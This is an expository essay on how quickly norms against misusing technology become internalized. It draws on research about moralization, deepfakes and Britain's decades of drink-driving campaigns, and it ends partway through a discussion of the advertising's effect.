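# How quickly new moral norms about technology misuse become widely internalized

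## What it means for a norm to be internalized, and how to time it

New technologies often make new kinds of harm possible before most people have an opinion about them. Cars made drunkenness a danger to strangers, and file-sharing software let anyone share a copied album with thousands of people. Over years or decades, people may come to feel that such an act is wrong, though for some acts this never happens. Researchers call it moralization when people start to judge an act they once thought morally neutral, and norm change when a group starts to expect different behaviour of its members. The speed of the shift matters for any young technology, including artificial intelligence, because until it happens, restraint depends on the law and the few people who already object.

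Drink-driving in Britain is a standard example of a large change. In 1979, over half of male drivers drove after drinking every week. In 2014, 92% of people said they would feel ashamed to be caught doing it, according to a government press release, *92% of people feel ashamed to drink and drive* (2014). The contrast is real, but the two figures measure different things. The 1979 figure measures behaviour and counts driving after any amount of alcohol. Bullmore and Watkins (2012), in *How thirty years of drink drive communications saved almost 2,000 lives*, an advertising agency's account of the government's campaigns, give much lower shares for driving after six units or more (about three pints of beer), between 15% and 21% in 1980–81, depending on the age group. The 2014 figure measures a feeling, and only the feeling of being caught. An estimate of how long the change took therefore depends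 on which behaviour or feeling is being timed.

### Norms, perceived norms and laws

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group expect each other to follow and enforce by approval and disapproval. A perceived norm is what a person believes others do or approve of, and it can be mistaken. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023), a review of research across the social sciences, describes a study of young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of them already supported women working outside the home, but they vastly underestimated how many other men agreed. Months after the researchers corrected this error, more women were in the labour force.

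A law is a rule that a state writes down and punishes people for breaking, whereas people follow an internalized norm, even when nobody is watching, because breaking it would feel wrong or shameful. Gelfand and colleagues describe it as a norm that people follow as an end in itself. They say that people who hold such a norm find it painful to break even when they would benefit, and tend to criticize or punish others who break it.

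Drink-driving in Britain suggests that a norm may still not be widely internalized years after it becomes law. Britain introduced its first legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood in October 1967 (Department for Transport, 2017). Eleven years later, in 1978, 55% of young male drivers still agreed that it was bad luck if someone got caught drink-driving. Those drivers did not necessarily think drink-driving was harmless, but they seem to have seen getting caught as a hazard rather than a cause for shame.

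Texting while driving in the United States shows the opposite mismatch. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed about 2,700 licensed drivers in the summer of 2025. 94% expected people important to them to disapprove of typing a message while driving, and 93% called it very or extremely dangerous, but 28% said they had done it in the previous 30 days. For driving over the alcohol limit, 97% expected disapproval and only 7% admitted doing it. Nearly half had driven 15 mph over a freeway limit in the past month, and fewer than half thought this very dangerous. Most expected some disapproval for speeding, but only 41% expected complete disapproval, compared with 86% for drink-driving.

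Horne, Tinkler and Przepiorka argue in *Behavioral Regularities and Norm Stickiness* that people assume others disapprove less of an act when it is common, which could explain why an act stays common even when nearly everyone expects some disapproval. They tested this with short invented scenarios whose details they varied. When a scenario described a privacy-invading technology as more widely used, participants expected less disapproval of it and became more willing to use it. Consistent with this, about 88% of the American drivers thought that others in their neighbourhood used a phone while driving at least sometimes, and those who thought it common were more likely to do it themselves. A survey cannot show whether the belief or the behaviour came first, since people who text while driving may also like to believe that everyone does.

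### Ways of measuring internalization

The simplest way to measure whether people have internalized a norm is to ask them whether the act is wrong. In the 2014 British survey, 91% called drink-driving unacceptable. The question is easy to repeat for decades, but respondents can call an act wrong without acting on that view, and some misstate their views to fit in. It also distinguishes poorly between acts that nearly everyone condemns. The disapproval American drivers expect for texting at the wheel and for drink-driving differs by only three percentage points, while the rates of the two behaviours differ by a factor of four.

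Disapproval of others is a little more demanding as a measure, since respondents have to judge a person. In the same British survey, 88% said they would think badly of someone who drinks and drives. This measure doesn't detect hypocrisy or milder inconsistency. About 78% of the American drivers considered themselves safer than other drivers, and someone who believes that can condemn a stranger's texting while driving and excuse their own.

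Expected shame comes closer to the definition, provided the question separates guilt from the fear of losing respect or getting caught. Grasmick and Bursik (1990), in *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, interviewed 360 adults in an American city in 1985 about tax cheating, petty theft and drunk driving. They asked separately whether respondents would feel guilty, whether people whose opinions they valued would lose respect for them, and whether they would get caught. Before asking about guilt, the interviewers pointed out that a person might not consider an illegal act so wrong. The British question, on shame at getting caught, mixes conscience, reputation and arrest. Another item in the British survey has the same flaw. It found that 45% would rather tell their partner that they regularly watch pornography than confess to being caught drink-driving, which reflects how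 people feel about being found out.

In Grasmick and Bursik's data, expected guilt and expected legal punishment were each associated with a weaker intention to drive drunk, after controlling for past offences. Expected loss of respect did not reliably improve the prediction. It correlated strongly with guilt (0.63, where 1 is a perfect match), so survey questions about only one will also measure much of the other. Grasmick and Bursik also reject the idea that people who have internalized a norm cannot break it, because that would mean people never do what they think is wrong. They treat guilt as a drawback that people weigh against the benefits of an act, so in their view internalization makes the act rarer but does not eliminate it.

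Different measures of internalization can change at very different speeds. *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law* (Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey, 1991) compared surveys taken in Oklahoma City before and after an anti-littering campaign. Between 1982 and 1989, the share who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty about littering rose from 37% to 67%. The share who were sure that others would lose respect for them rose from 8% to 21%, and the share who expected to litter anyway fell only from 39% to 31%. By 1989 the norm looked established if measured by guilt, but had hardly begun to take hold if measured by expected loss of respect. *Reduction in Drunk Driving as a Response to Increased Threats of Shame* (Grasmick, Bursik and Arneklev, 1993) found a similar change in the same city. Between 1982 and 1990, people came to expect more shame and drove drunk less,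 though they thought legal punishment no more certain. Both studies compare two samples from one city, so they are better evidence of what changed than of why.

Some psychologists look for a stronger sign of moral conviction called consequence insensitivity, which means believing that an act is wrong even if it were shown to do no harm. Their main test case is genetically modified food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin found that 64% of a sample matched to the US population opposed it, and that 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. In a later version of the question, which Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) presented at a conference, respondents could say they wanted a practice banned no matter how large its benefits and how small its risks.

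Researchers dispute whether people mean this. Gray and Schein, in *No Absolutism Here* (2016), reanalysed the original data and reported that perceived harm explained 30 times more of the variation in supposed absolutists' moral judgments than disgust did, a figure that Scott, Inbar and Rozin reject. Gray and Schein called the result "empty absolutism", a hypothetical answer to a hypothetical question. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* likewise argues that opponents simply think the food is unsafe and has little value. Inbar and colleagues' own slides give the critics some support, since between 9% and 31% of professed absolutists changed their minds, depending on the kind of argument they were given. The question probably does identify people with firm views, but it is weak evidence that those views would survive proof of safety. It can also miss norms that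 are based on harm but just as internalized. For example, a person who would feel terrible about driving drunk might well relax about it if alcohol turned out not to affect driving.

Behaviour when unobserved is the measure that best fits the definition of internalization, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Gelfand and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance with a norm dropped drastically once participants were anonymous, which suggests that some of what looks like conscience is concern for reputation. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly rely on self-reports. To make these more reliable, the British tracking surveys of 1979 to 1997 asked people about occasions when they had been drinking and, separately, how they had left the venue, so that respondents could not easily tell what the survey was for. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *A brief history of drink-driving policy*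 cites a motoring organisation's figure, obtained without that disguise, that around 5 million British drivers admitted in 2017 that they might have driven over the limit in the past year. Low numbers are also ambiguous, because drivers may avoid drunk driving out of fear of being caught rather than shame, and some 63% of American drivers think a drunk driver is likely to get caught.

No single measure is enough to show that a norm has been internalized. The evidence is most convincing when people condemn the misuse, feel guilty about it whether or not they are caught, and rarely do it even when detection is unlikely. Few historical cases have records of all three.

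### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, an article on how states come to accept new standards of conduct, divide the development of a norm into three stages, which they call emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt the norm. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. In the cascade, states adopt the norm largely because other states have, and because they want to conform, look legitimate and think well of themselves. By the internalization stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most people now have with women's right to vote.

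A new norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, the share of a group that must adopt it before most of the rest follow. Finnemore and Sikkink note that among states this rarely happens before a third have adopted. Women's suffrage took from the 1848 Seneca Falls convention on women's rights until 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of those then existing. Some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Support for the ban on land mines grew much faster, from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December. In one laboratory experiment that Gelfand and colleagues describe, a smaller share was enough to tip the group, a committed minority of about 25%.

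The model shows the order in which a norm's stages occur but is a poor guide to how long they take. Its actors are states, and a government can sign a treaty quickly, whereas a norm among drivers spreads only as individuals change their minds or new drivers replace them. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that many norms never reach a tipping point. The campaign against alcohol failed even though it shared many organizers with the suffrage movement, which succeeded. They suggest that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people spread more easily, especially when the act leads directly to the injury. This would explain why norms against drinking and smoking gained force once people knew about the effects on bystanders and unborn children.

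Their account implies that the last stage of internalization may be the least documented. While people are still arguing about a norm, they leave a record of speeches, excuses and survey questions. Once they take it for granted, they stop talking about it, and pollsters have less reason to ask.

### Five dates and one lag

To turn such a history into a number, a timeline needs five dates:

1. The technology in common use, when enough people have it for the misuse to be an ordinary temptation.
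2. The harm publicly shown, when evidence that the act injures people reaches a wide audience.
3. The first law aimed at the act.
4. A majority calling the act wrong.
5. Near-consensus with shame, when around nine people in ten condemn the act and most would feel ashamed to do it.

The lag is the number of years from the public demonstration of a harm (the second date) to the internalization of a norm against it (the fifth). The dates don't always fall in the same order, since a law can come before most people disapprove, as Britain's alcohol limit seems to have done, or long after.

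The start date greatly affects how long internalization appears to take. Bullmore and Watkins's history of British drink-driving includes at least five events that a historian could defend as the beginning, and the table shows the number of years from each to the 2014 survey.

| Start | Event | Years to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | Police first charge someone with drink-driving, a taxi driver who hit a building in London's New Bond Street | 117 |
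| 1932 | Government tightens the law on drink-driving | 82 |
| 1959 | Medical Research Council publishes a study of small doses of alcohol and a skill resembling driving | 55 |
| 1967 | Parliament sets a blood alcohol limit | 47 |
| 1979 | First year with accurate records of attitudes, behaviour and casualties | 35 |

The definition of lag suggests starting the clock at the harm date, but the right start also depends on how one words the norm. The taxi crash in New Bond Street showed that a drunk man should not drive. The 1959 study showed something less obvious, that a few drinks impair a driver who feels fine. "Do not drive drunk" is much older than "do not drive after three pints", and British drivers were still ignoring the second norm in 1979. For that norm, 1959 is the better start. The worst of the five dates is 1979, because it marks only when the government began keeping good records,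 and measuring the lag from then would make any campaign that began at the same time look more effective than it was.

Sources sometimes get dates wrong. The 2014 press release gives 1,640 drink-drive deaths for 1967, but the Department for Transport's later figures give the same number for 1979, when official statistics began. The wrong date makes the fall in deaths look twelve years longer.

The end date is also uncertain. The 2014 survey found a norm that had probably been in place for some time, so 55 years is an upper limit on the lag. Other cases have no end date because people have not yet internalized the norm, as with texting while driving, if we judge by behaviour. For these cases, which statisticians call censored, the years so far give only a minimum. Leaving them out of an average makes moral change look faster than it is, because the slowest norms are the most likely not to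 be internalized yet.

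## How a neutral act comes to feel wrong

A norm can take hold in a population only once many people see an act as wrong. The psychologist Paul Rozin described this change in a person as a preference turning into a value. Someone who dislikes olives has a preference. She doesn't mind other people eating them, and nobody expects her to give reasons. Someone who thinks eating animals is wrong holds a value, and probably cares what others eat too. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess argue in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997) that values last longer than preferences, matter more to a person's sense of self, and lead people to look for more reasons to support them.

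Parents also pass values on to their children more effectively than they pass on tastes, and governments will enforce a value but rarely a taste. Rozin (1999), in *The Process of Moralization*, adds that a moralized act attracts research that supports the new view, and that people feel entitled to criticize those who still do it. He thought moralization was more likely in mainly Protestant cultures, when an act harms children, or when people associate it with a stigmatized group. Moralization can also reverse. In 1997 Rozin and colleagues gave divorce and marijuana as examples of things Americans were ceasing to treat as moral questions.

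### Vegetarians and smokers

Vegetarians gave Rozin a useful comparison because some give up meat because they think it wrong to kill animals, and others to be healthier. Since both groups avoid the same food, differences between them may reflect the moral motive. In 1987 the researchers advertised on the University of Pennsylvania campus and in a nearby natural-food store for people who avoided meat, and analysed questionnaires from 103 of them. Of these, 36 had started for moral or ecological reasons, 26 had started for health, and the rest had mixed or other motives.

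People who had started avoiding meat for moral reasons found it more disgusting than people who had started for health reasons, averaging 9.9 compared with 6.9 on a combined measure of disgust. They also refused a wider range of animal foods and gave more reasons for abstaining, including some unrelated to animals or health. For example, they were more inclined to believe that eating meat makes people aggressive. This fits the idea that people gather arguments for a moral position once they hold it. However, the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether the disgust came before or after the moral view.

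They predicted that moral vegetarians would dislike the taste, smell and texture of meat more than health vegetarians did, but found no reliable difference. In an earlier study that they cite, about 48% of vegetarians reported having craved meat, and the moral vegetarians were as likely to have craved it as the others. Thinking an act wrong evidently does not make it less tempting, which may help explain why so many drivers who expect disapproval for texting at the wheel still do it.

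Rozin's other main case was smoking. He and Singh (1999) surveyed 715 Americans from three generations and found that disgust at smoking strongly predicted whether a person thought it immoral, and predicted this better than the belief that smoking is harmful. They also found some evidence that people who thought second-hand smoke harmful were more likely to condemn smoking (summarized in Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding the Process of Moralization*).

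A habit that harms only the smoker gives other people little reason to object, except on the smoker's behalf. Rozin and colleagues argued that once Americans began debating the harm of second-hand smoke, people felt entitled to criticize smokers, and governments could restrict smoking (as they later did much more widely, through smoke-free laws). People also seemed more annoyed by smoke in their eyes, and perhaps more disgusted by ash and cigarette butts. Smoke had always stung, so if this is right, a moral judgment can change how people experience an ordinary nuisance. The researchers based this claim on their observations of American life, not on surveys that followed people through the change.

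### Three attempts to moralize meat-eating

Feinberg and colleagues followed people through this change. They chose meat-eating because few Americans already saw it as a moral issue, and only about 3% were vegetarian or vegan. In each of three studies, they gave people reasons to think eating meat might be wrong and surveyed them repeatedly. They measured moralization on a five-point scale, with questions such as how far a person's position on eating meat reflected their core moral beliefs.

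The first study took place in an introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto, taught by a professor who often discussed animal suffering and the mental abilities of animals. Aspiring psychology majors had to take the course, so probably few students chose it for what it taught about animals. Halfway through the semester, students wrote a short opinion piece on whether humans should eat meat. The researchers surveyed them at the beginning, middle and end of the semester.

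Some of the students may have told the researchers what they thought their professor wanted to hear. So for the other two studies, the researchers built their own short course and gave it to American adults who ate meat. It had seven online sessions over about a month, alternating four questionnaires with three sets of videos showing how animals suffer when people raise and kill them for food. For the third study, they admitted only frequent meat-eaters who had answered "not at all" when asked whether eating meat was immoral.

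| Participants | Completed every stage | Period | Moralized the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian psychology students | 135 | One semester | 48 (36%) |
| American meat-eaters | 239 | About a month | 57 (24%) |
| American meat-eaters who saw nothing immoral in it | 350 | About a month | 46 (13%) |

Another 40 students had already moralized the issue when the course began. The people in the last row of the table are the closest match to people encountering a new technology, since they started with no objection. A month of concentrated exposure changed about one in eight of them.

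Among the people who did change, scores rose steadily, by roughly one point on the five-point scale in each study. The researchers looked for other patterns, such as a sudden conversion or an early rise that levelled off, and found none. This suggests that repeated exposure matters more than a single shock, at least for an act that people enjoy and have done all their lives.

But in the second study, 136 of the 239 participants moralized meat-eating slightly less as the course went on, and in the third study, too, more people moved away from the moral view than adopted it. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist obvious pressure to change. In the second study, the scores of those who resisted fell by only 0.05 points per questionnaire, while those of people who came to moralize meat-eating more rose by 0.41. Most people who disliked the message had started with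 little moral concern about meat and ended with slightly less.

These studies have weaknesses that probably make moralization look easier than it is. They had no comparison group that saw unrelated material. The researchers grouped people by how their scores changed, so some of the people they counted as moralizers may have had scores that rose by chance, though the steady rise makes this less likely. Many people dropped out, including more than half of the 912 who qualified for the third study, and those who stayed may have been more open to the subject. The researchers didn't contact anyone again after the course ended, so nobody knows whether the new convictions lasted. A month is therefore a reasonable estimate of how quickly a willing person can form a moral view, but the studies provide little evidence of how long that view takes to become an internalized norm.

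### What pushed people and what held them back

The best predictors of who would moralize eating meat were emotion and what Rozin called moral piggybacking. The emotions were guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage or sadness at the thought of eating meat. In moral piggybacking, a person connects an act to a principle they already hold. For instance, someone who has always thought it wrong to cause needless suffering may come to see eating pork as wrong for that reason.

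Other beliefs also mattered, such as how much animals suffer and how similar they are to humans. But when Feinberg and colleagues put all the predictors into one analysis in the third study, only emotion and piggybacking still made a difference. The other beliefs seemed to work through those two. If so, learning that an act causes harm does little unless the harm upsets a person or reminds them of a rule they already accept. Emotion and piggybacking also seemed to reinforce each other, since people who felt guilty were more likely to connect meat-eating with their principles, and vice versa.

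The evidence for piggybacking is somewhat circular. The researchers measured it by asking students how much the professor's remarks made them think about their own values, which is close to asking whether they saw a moral issue. They reply that people did not treat the questions as the same, since the two sets of answers were only moderately correlated when first measured (0.37 to 0.43 across the studies). Even so, the overlap may make piggybacking look more powerful than it is.

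In the third study, the odds of moralizing nearly tripled with each extra point on a five-point measure of how central being moral was to a person's identity. Women, older people, white people and more religious people were also more likely to moralize in that study, but no such differences appeared among the students. Political ideology made no difference in either American study.

Pleasure was the most consistent obstacle to moralization. In all three studies, people who found meat tastier were less likely to moralize eating it. In the third study, people also moralized less as they came to see meat-eating as more natural. Many misuses of technology are similarly hard to moralize because they are convenient or enjoyable, and people who give them up notice the loss at once.

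Several excuses did not slow moralization as Feinberg and colleagues had expected. People who felt social pressure to eat meat were, if anything, slightly more likely to see it as a moral issue, and so, to a lesser degree, were those who believed that people need meat to survive. The researchers suspect that moralization produces these excuses, because someone who has begun to feel uneasy about a habit needs reasons to keep it up. If they are right, a growing number of excuses for an act could be an early sign that opinion is turning against it.

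The people who moralized changed their opinions more than they intended to change their behaviour. The American participants rated how likely they were to become vegetarian, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Those who had moralized averaged 2.74 in the second study and 2.28 in the third, below the middle of the scale but above the 1.33 and 1.47 of those who had resisted. They were more willing to limit how much meat they ate, averaging 3.91 and 3.72. They stated these intentions at the end of a course about animal suffering, and what they went on to eat may have changed less.

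### Harm or emotion

Psychologists disagree about whether harm or emotion does more to moralize an act. Some of them also took part in the dispute over genetically modified food. Yoel Inbar, who reported absolute opposition to such food, is one of Feinberg's co-authors. Kurt Gray, who dismissed that result as empty absolutism, co-wrote the main recent paper supporting the harm explanation, *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the theory that people judge an act wrong to the extent that it resembles someone deliberately hurting a vulnerable victim.

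In a survey of 700 American adults, Pratt and colleagues distinguished three kinds of harm that people might see in poor health: harm to oneself, to other individuals, and to society. Only harm to other individuals reliably predicted whether people saw health as a moral matter, and it accounted for about a quarter of the differences between them. The same was true in a smaller survey for seven of eight specific issues, including smoking, exercise and staying home when sick, but not for access to health insurance. People may therefore be more likely to moralize a habit when they can picture someone else it harms than when they hear that it costs taxpayers money or endangers the person who has it.

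Surveys like these cannot show that seeing harm in an act makes people moralize it, because people who already condemn the act may exaggerate the damage it does. So the researchers also ran two experiments. In one, 196 adults read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. In some versions Jordan's illness was highly contagious, and in some it covered Jordan's body in oozing boils. Participants saw the visit as much more of a moral issue when Jordan could infect others, but the boils made no reliable difference.

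The other experiment used an act that few people moralize. In it, 282 adults read that Jordan had either started or stopped taking a sleep aid, and rated how much they saw sleep aids as a moral issue. They then read that choices like Jordan's either caused 2,000 traffic deaths a year by making drivers drowsy or prevented 2,000 by making them more alert. Their average rating rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. The largest rise, 0.37 points, was among people who read that taking the drug caused deaths.

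One message about strangers dying therefore shifted opinion slightly within minutes, but the average rating was still close to "not at all" a moral issue. Everyone in the experiment read a second story about deaths caused or prevented, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from answering the same questions twice. The message about preventing deaths also raised the rating, so the scale measures whether people see a moral question, not whether they think the act is wrong. On a separate question, people judged the choice worse if it caused deaths and better if it prevented them.

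*Attitude Moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) presents evidence against the view that an act comes to feel wrong because people see it as harmful. In one experiment, participants did what they believed was a recognition task. Some were shown photographs of aborted fetuses, while others were shown abused animals, overflowing toilets or everyday objects. The pictures flashed on a screen for either 14 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, or 250 milliseconds. Participants then gave their views on abortion in what seemed to be an unrelated study. Moral conviction about abortion rose only among people who had consciously seen the pictures of fetuses. In a repeat of the experiment, disgust explained this effect and perceived harm did not.

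Their other evidence comes from surveys of a large sample of Americans in September 2012 and again shortly before that year's presidential election. People who felt enthusiastic about their own candidate, or hostile towards the other one, came to hold stronger moral convictions about that candidate. Fear made no difference, and neither did how much harm or good people expected from either man's victory.

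The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both found that disgust alone does not moralize an act when the disgust is unrelated to what might be wrong with it, as neither Jordan's boils nor the overflowing toilets had a reliable effect. They disagree about whether a person must see harm to moralize an act or only feel strongly about the issue itself. The abortion pictures cannot fully settle this, because a photograph of an aborted fetus both disgusts people and shows what opponents of abortion regard as the harm, and participants may not have been able to say which affected them.

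The kind of issue may also matter. Many Americans already had moral views about abortion and presidential candidates, so Skitka and colleagues were mostly measuring how a conviction gets stronger, whereas sleep aids were close to neutral. Skitka and colleagues suggest that an attitude may first become moral through a different process from the one that later strengthens it. Harm could then matter most at the start and emotion afterwards. The festival experiment doesn't quite fit this account, because many people already disapproved of going out while sick and harm still made a large difference. Most people begin with no opinion about a new technology, so evidence of a victim is probably the better starting point. Feinberg's results suggest that such evidence has little effect until it arouses feeling or reminds people of something they already condemn.

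### Sexual deepfakes and the quick route

Connecting a new act to an old wrong should be the fastest way to moralize it. People only have to recognize the act as an example of something they already condemn. They don't have to learn new facts about cause and effect, as they did with second-hand smoke, or watch a month of videos. How fast they recognize it depends on how obvious the resemblance is. Copying an album, for instance, doesn't feel much like stealing one, because the owner still has the original.

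Sexual deepfakes are a good test because they strongly resemble a familiar wrong, exposing someone sexually without their consent. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that software has altered or generated to show something that never happened. In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The technology was new, but many places already had laws against posting an ex-partner's nude photographs, often called revenge porn.

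Condemnation of deepfakes followed quickly. Reddit banned the forum where users shared the videos in February 2018, a few months after they first appeared. In June 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, and withdrew it within days of the first press reports. The same year, Virginia extended its law against spreading nude images without consent to cover faked ones. Legislators could add deepfakes to an existing offence without needing a new theory of why they were wrong.

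National laws took longer. Two passed in 2025, more than seven years after the first deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or computer-generated, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody else ever sees it, or to ask someone else to make one.

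The two laws deal with acts that some people may not see as equally wrong. Publishing a fake nude closely resembles publishing a stolen one, and the victim suffers much the same humiliation. Making a fake nude in private is less like publishing a stolen one, and some people may compare it to a sexual fantasy or a crude drawing, which they consider nobody else's business. People who judge a new act by comparing it to a familiar one can find an innocent comparison as easily as a damning one, especially when it suits them.

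Early bans show what companies and legislators thought, which may differ from public opinion. The best international evidence on public opinion is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered deepfake pornography harmful, even though public awareness of it was still low. People seem to have judged it before they knew much about the technology, as one would expect if they were comparing it with an older wrong. With meat-eating, by contrast, people had known the practice all their lives and still needed persuading that it was wrong.

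However, in a 2025 UK survey, one in four people either saw nothing wrong with sexual deepfakes made without consent or were neutral about them. These two groups may behave differently. People who are neutral may never have thought about the issue and could change their minds after meeting a victim, while people who see nothing wrong have reached a conclusion. British opinion is still well short of near-consensus, so sexual deepfakes are a censored case, with a lag of at least about eight years, measured from the first videos to the survey.

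Behaviour has been even slower to change. In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted to making, sharing or otherwise being involved in deepfake pornography, and 2.2% said they had been victims. People reported both even in countries with specific laws against it. In 2026, another survey found that 7% of 7,200 adults had been victims. The difference between the two results is not a growth rate, because the surveys were separate. Both also rely on people knowing that someone has made a fake of them. Many victims probably never find out, which would make the true numbers higher.

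"Nudify" apps, the successors to DeepNude, need only an ordinary photograph and a few moments, whereas the first deepfakes took many images and some technical skill. Users can act alone at home, where they face no disapproval from others and little risk of being caught, so an internalized norm is the main restraint. Yet surveys on deepfakes mostly ask whether the practice is wrong or harmful, not whether people would feel guilty about doing it in secret.

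The case shows that people can condemn a new misuse almost as soon as they hear of it if it clearly resembles an old one. The resemblance is much less effective at persuading the last quarter of the population or stopping those who are tempted. Even a small minority without the norm can do a great deal of harm, because one person with a nudify app can make fakes of every woman in an office in an afternoon, whereas a drunk driver endangers the people on one stretch of road for one evening.

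## Campaigns: drink-driving and jaywalking

Unlike sexual deepfakes, drink-driving did not resemble a wrong that people already condemned. Drinking and driving were both respectable, and most people who combined them got home safely. Governments and campaigners in Britain and the United States spent decades trying to make this common habit feel shameful. Both countries ran surveys during that time, so drink-driving is one of the better-documented attempts to create a norm deliberately.

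### Britain's breath test

For seventy years after the first drink-driving charge in 1897, British law covered only drivers whom a court found unfit to drive. Even after 1962, when courts began to hear evidence from blood tests, drivers with very high levels of alcohol often went free. In *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, a survey of drink-driving laws around the world, the sociologist Ross (1981) blames the vague definition of the offence and the sympathy of jurors, many of whom probably drove after drinking themselves.

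The Road Safety Act of 1967 replaced the court's judgment with a fixed limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and let the police use roadside breath tests to find drivers above it. The British Medical Association had also wanted random tests, but the government gave way to civil-liberties objections, so police could test only drivers who had crashed, committed a moving traffic offence or given some reason to suspect drinking. The Act did not increase the penalties.

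Its immediate effect was large. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when drivers are most likely to have been drinking, fell by 66% between September and October 1967. In weekday commuting hours they barely changed, so better weather or safer roads probably do not explain the drop. The share of drivers who admitted to drinking and driving fell from 60% in September to 48% in January. Among drivers killed in crashes, the share over the new limit fell from 25% to 15%. (Bullmore and Watkins give these last two figures as the share of all crashes that involved alcohol, which would be a much bigger claim.)

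In January 1970 the transport minister told Parliament that about 1,000 fewer people a year had died on the roads since the Act (Hansard, 1970). By then the effect was already wearing off. In a separate official series, the share of killed drivers who were over the limit fell from 32% in the first nine months of 1967, before the law took effect, to 20% in 1968, then rose to 38% by 1975.

Ross's explanation is that drivers at first overestimated their chances of getting caught. The government spent £350,000 on publicity, and newspapers kept the law in view by reporting its loopholes, such as taking a drink after a crash to calm one's nerves, which spoiled the evidence. But in 1970 the police gave only about one breath test for every two million miles driven, and drivers gradually learned from experience that they were unlikely to be tested. They were also drinking more by the 1970s, but Ross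 points out that in 1967 they had separated drinking from driving without drinking less.

Many of those enforcing the law disliked it. Officers used the tests so sparingly that the government had to throw away hundreds of thousands of expired kits. Judges acquitted drivers on technicalities, in one case because the suspect had walked 160 yards towards a police station to take the test. The Act frightened people for a few years, but it seems to have changed few minds about whether drink-driving was wrong.

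### From risk to disgust

In 1979 the government began a long-running advertising campaign against drink-driving, at first at Christmas and later also in summer. For the first eight years the advertisements stressed risk, telling young men how badly a few drinks affected their driving and how likely the police were to catch them. Bullmore and Watkins report that young men's beliefs about both changed a good deal. Between 1978 and 1987, the share of young male drivers who blamed getting caught on bad luck fell from 55% to 26%, and the share who thought the police were unlikely to catch a careful driver fell from 35% to 21%.

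The belief that drink-driving was a normal part of life declined more slowly. In 1979, 61% of male drivers agreed that it was difficult to avoid some drinking and driving if they had any social life, and 51% still agreed in 1986.

In 1987 the campaign team began addressing everyone instead of young men, on the theory that young men would think twice if their friends and families shunned drink-drivers. The brief was to create disgust, and new advertisements showed schoolchildren reacting to a classmate's death and a fireman reacting to a crash involving a mother and baby. By contrast, the first government film on the subject, in 1964, had politely mentioned that four single whiskies could double the risk of an accident, according to *92% of people feel ashamed to drink and drive*. The new advertisements combined an innocent victim with a strong emotion, the two things that psychologists of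 moralization argue about.

By 1992 only 30% of men still said drink-driving was difficult to avoid. The share who said people they knew were criticizing drink-drivers more often had risen from 72% to 82%.

| Male drivers in Britain | 1979–80 | 1986–87 | 1992–93 | 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found it difficult to avoid some drink-driving | 61% | 51% | 30% | not available |
| Drove after any drinking | 51% | 37% | 35% | 23% |
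| Drove after six units or more | 15% (1980–81) | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The timing of changes in behaviour only loosely matched the change of strategy. Driving after heavy drinking had already fallen by more than half while the advertisements were still about risk. During the disgust campaign, the perceived norm changed faster than before, but the share of men who drove after any drinking fell from 37% to 31% by 1990–91 and was back at 35% two years later. It then dropped by a third in four years. People may need time to act on a new norm, or the surveys may be too noisy to show the timing. Among young men, whom the government worried about most, the share who drove after any drinking did fall, from 44% in 1986–87 to 31% in 1989–90.

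By the early 1990s, researchers who interviewed young men found that they strongly condemned drink-drivers but did not count themselves among them. The men thought of a drink-driver as someone visibly drunk, while they only drove after a "quick drink". The next advertisements therefore showed otherwise decent men killing people after a pint. Between 1992 and 1996, the share of male drivers who said it was wrong to drive after even a couple of drinks rose from 69% to 78%. The tracking figures that Bullmore and Watkins report include no earlier question about right and wrong, so a majority may have held this view some years before 1992.

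Casualties stopped falling even though the norm had grown stronger. Drink-driving killed or seriously injured 3,200 people in 1993 and 3,340 in 2002, a decade in which young people were drinking much more. The number fell again, to 1,480 in 2010, after the advertisements began to focus on the moment when a driver orders a second pint. The last of these campaigns focused on consequences for the driver, such as a criminal record and the loss of a job, so the government had partly returned to the message about risk.

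### How much the advertising achieved

Bullmore and Watkins wrote their history as an entry for an advertising award, and their agency, Leo Burnett, held the government's account at the time. They credit the advertising with preventing 12,305 deaths and serious injuries between 1988 and 2009, including almost 2,000 deaths. They based this estimate on a statistical model of drink-driving's share of all road deaths and serious injuries. Using the share removes the effect of anything that makes all driving safer, such as better cars. The model also allows for breath tests, unemployment, the weather and a tougher law in 1991, and links part of the remaining change to spending on advertisements.

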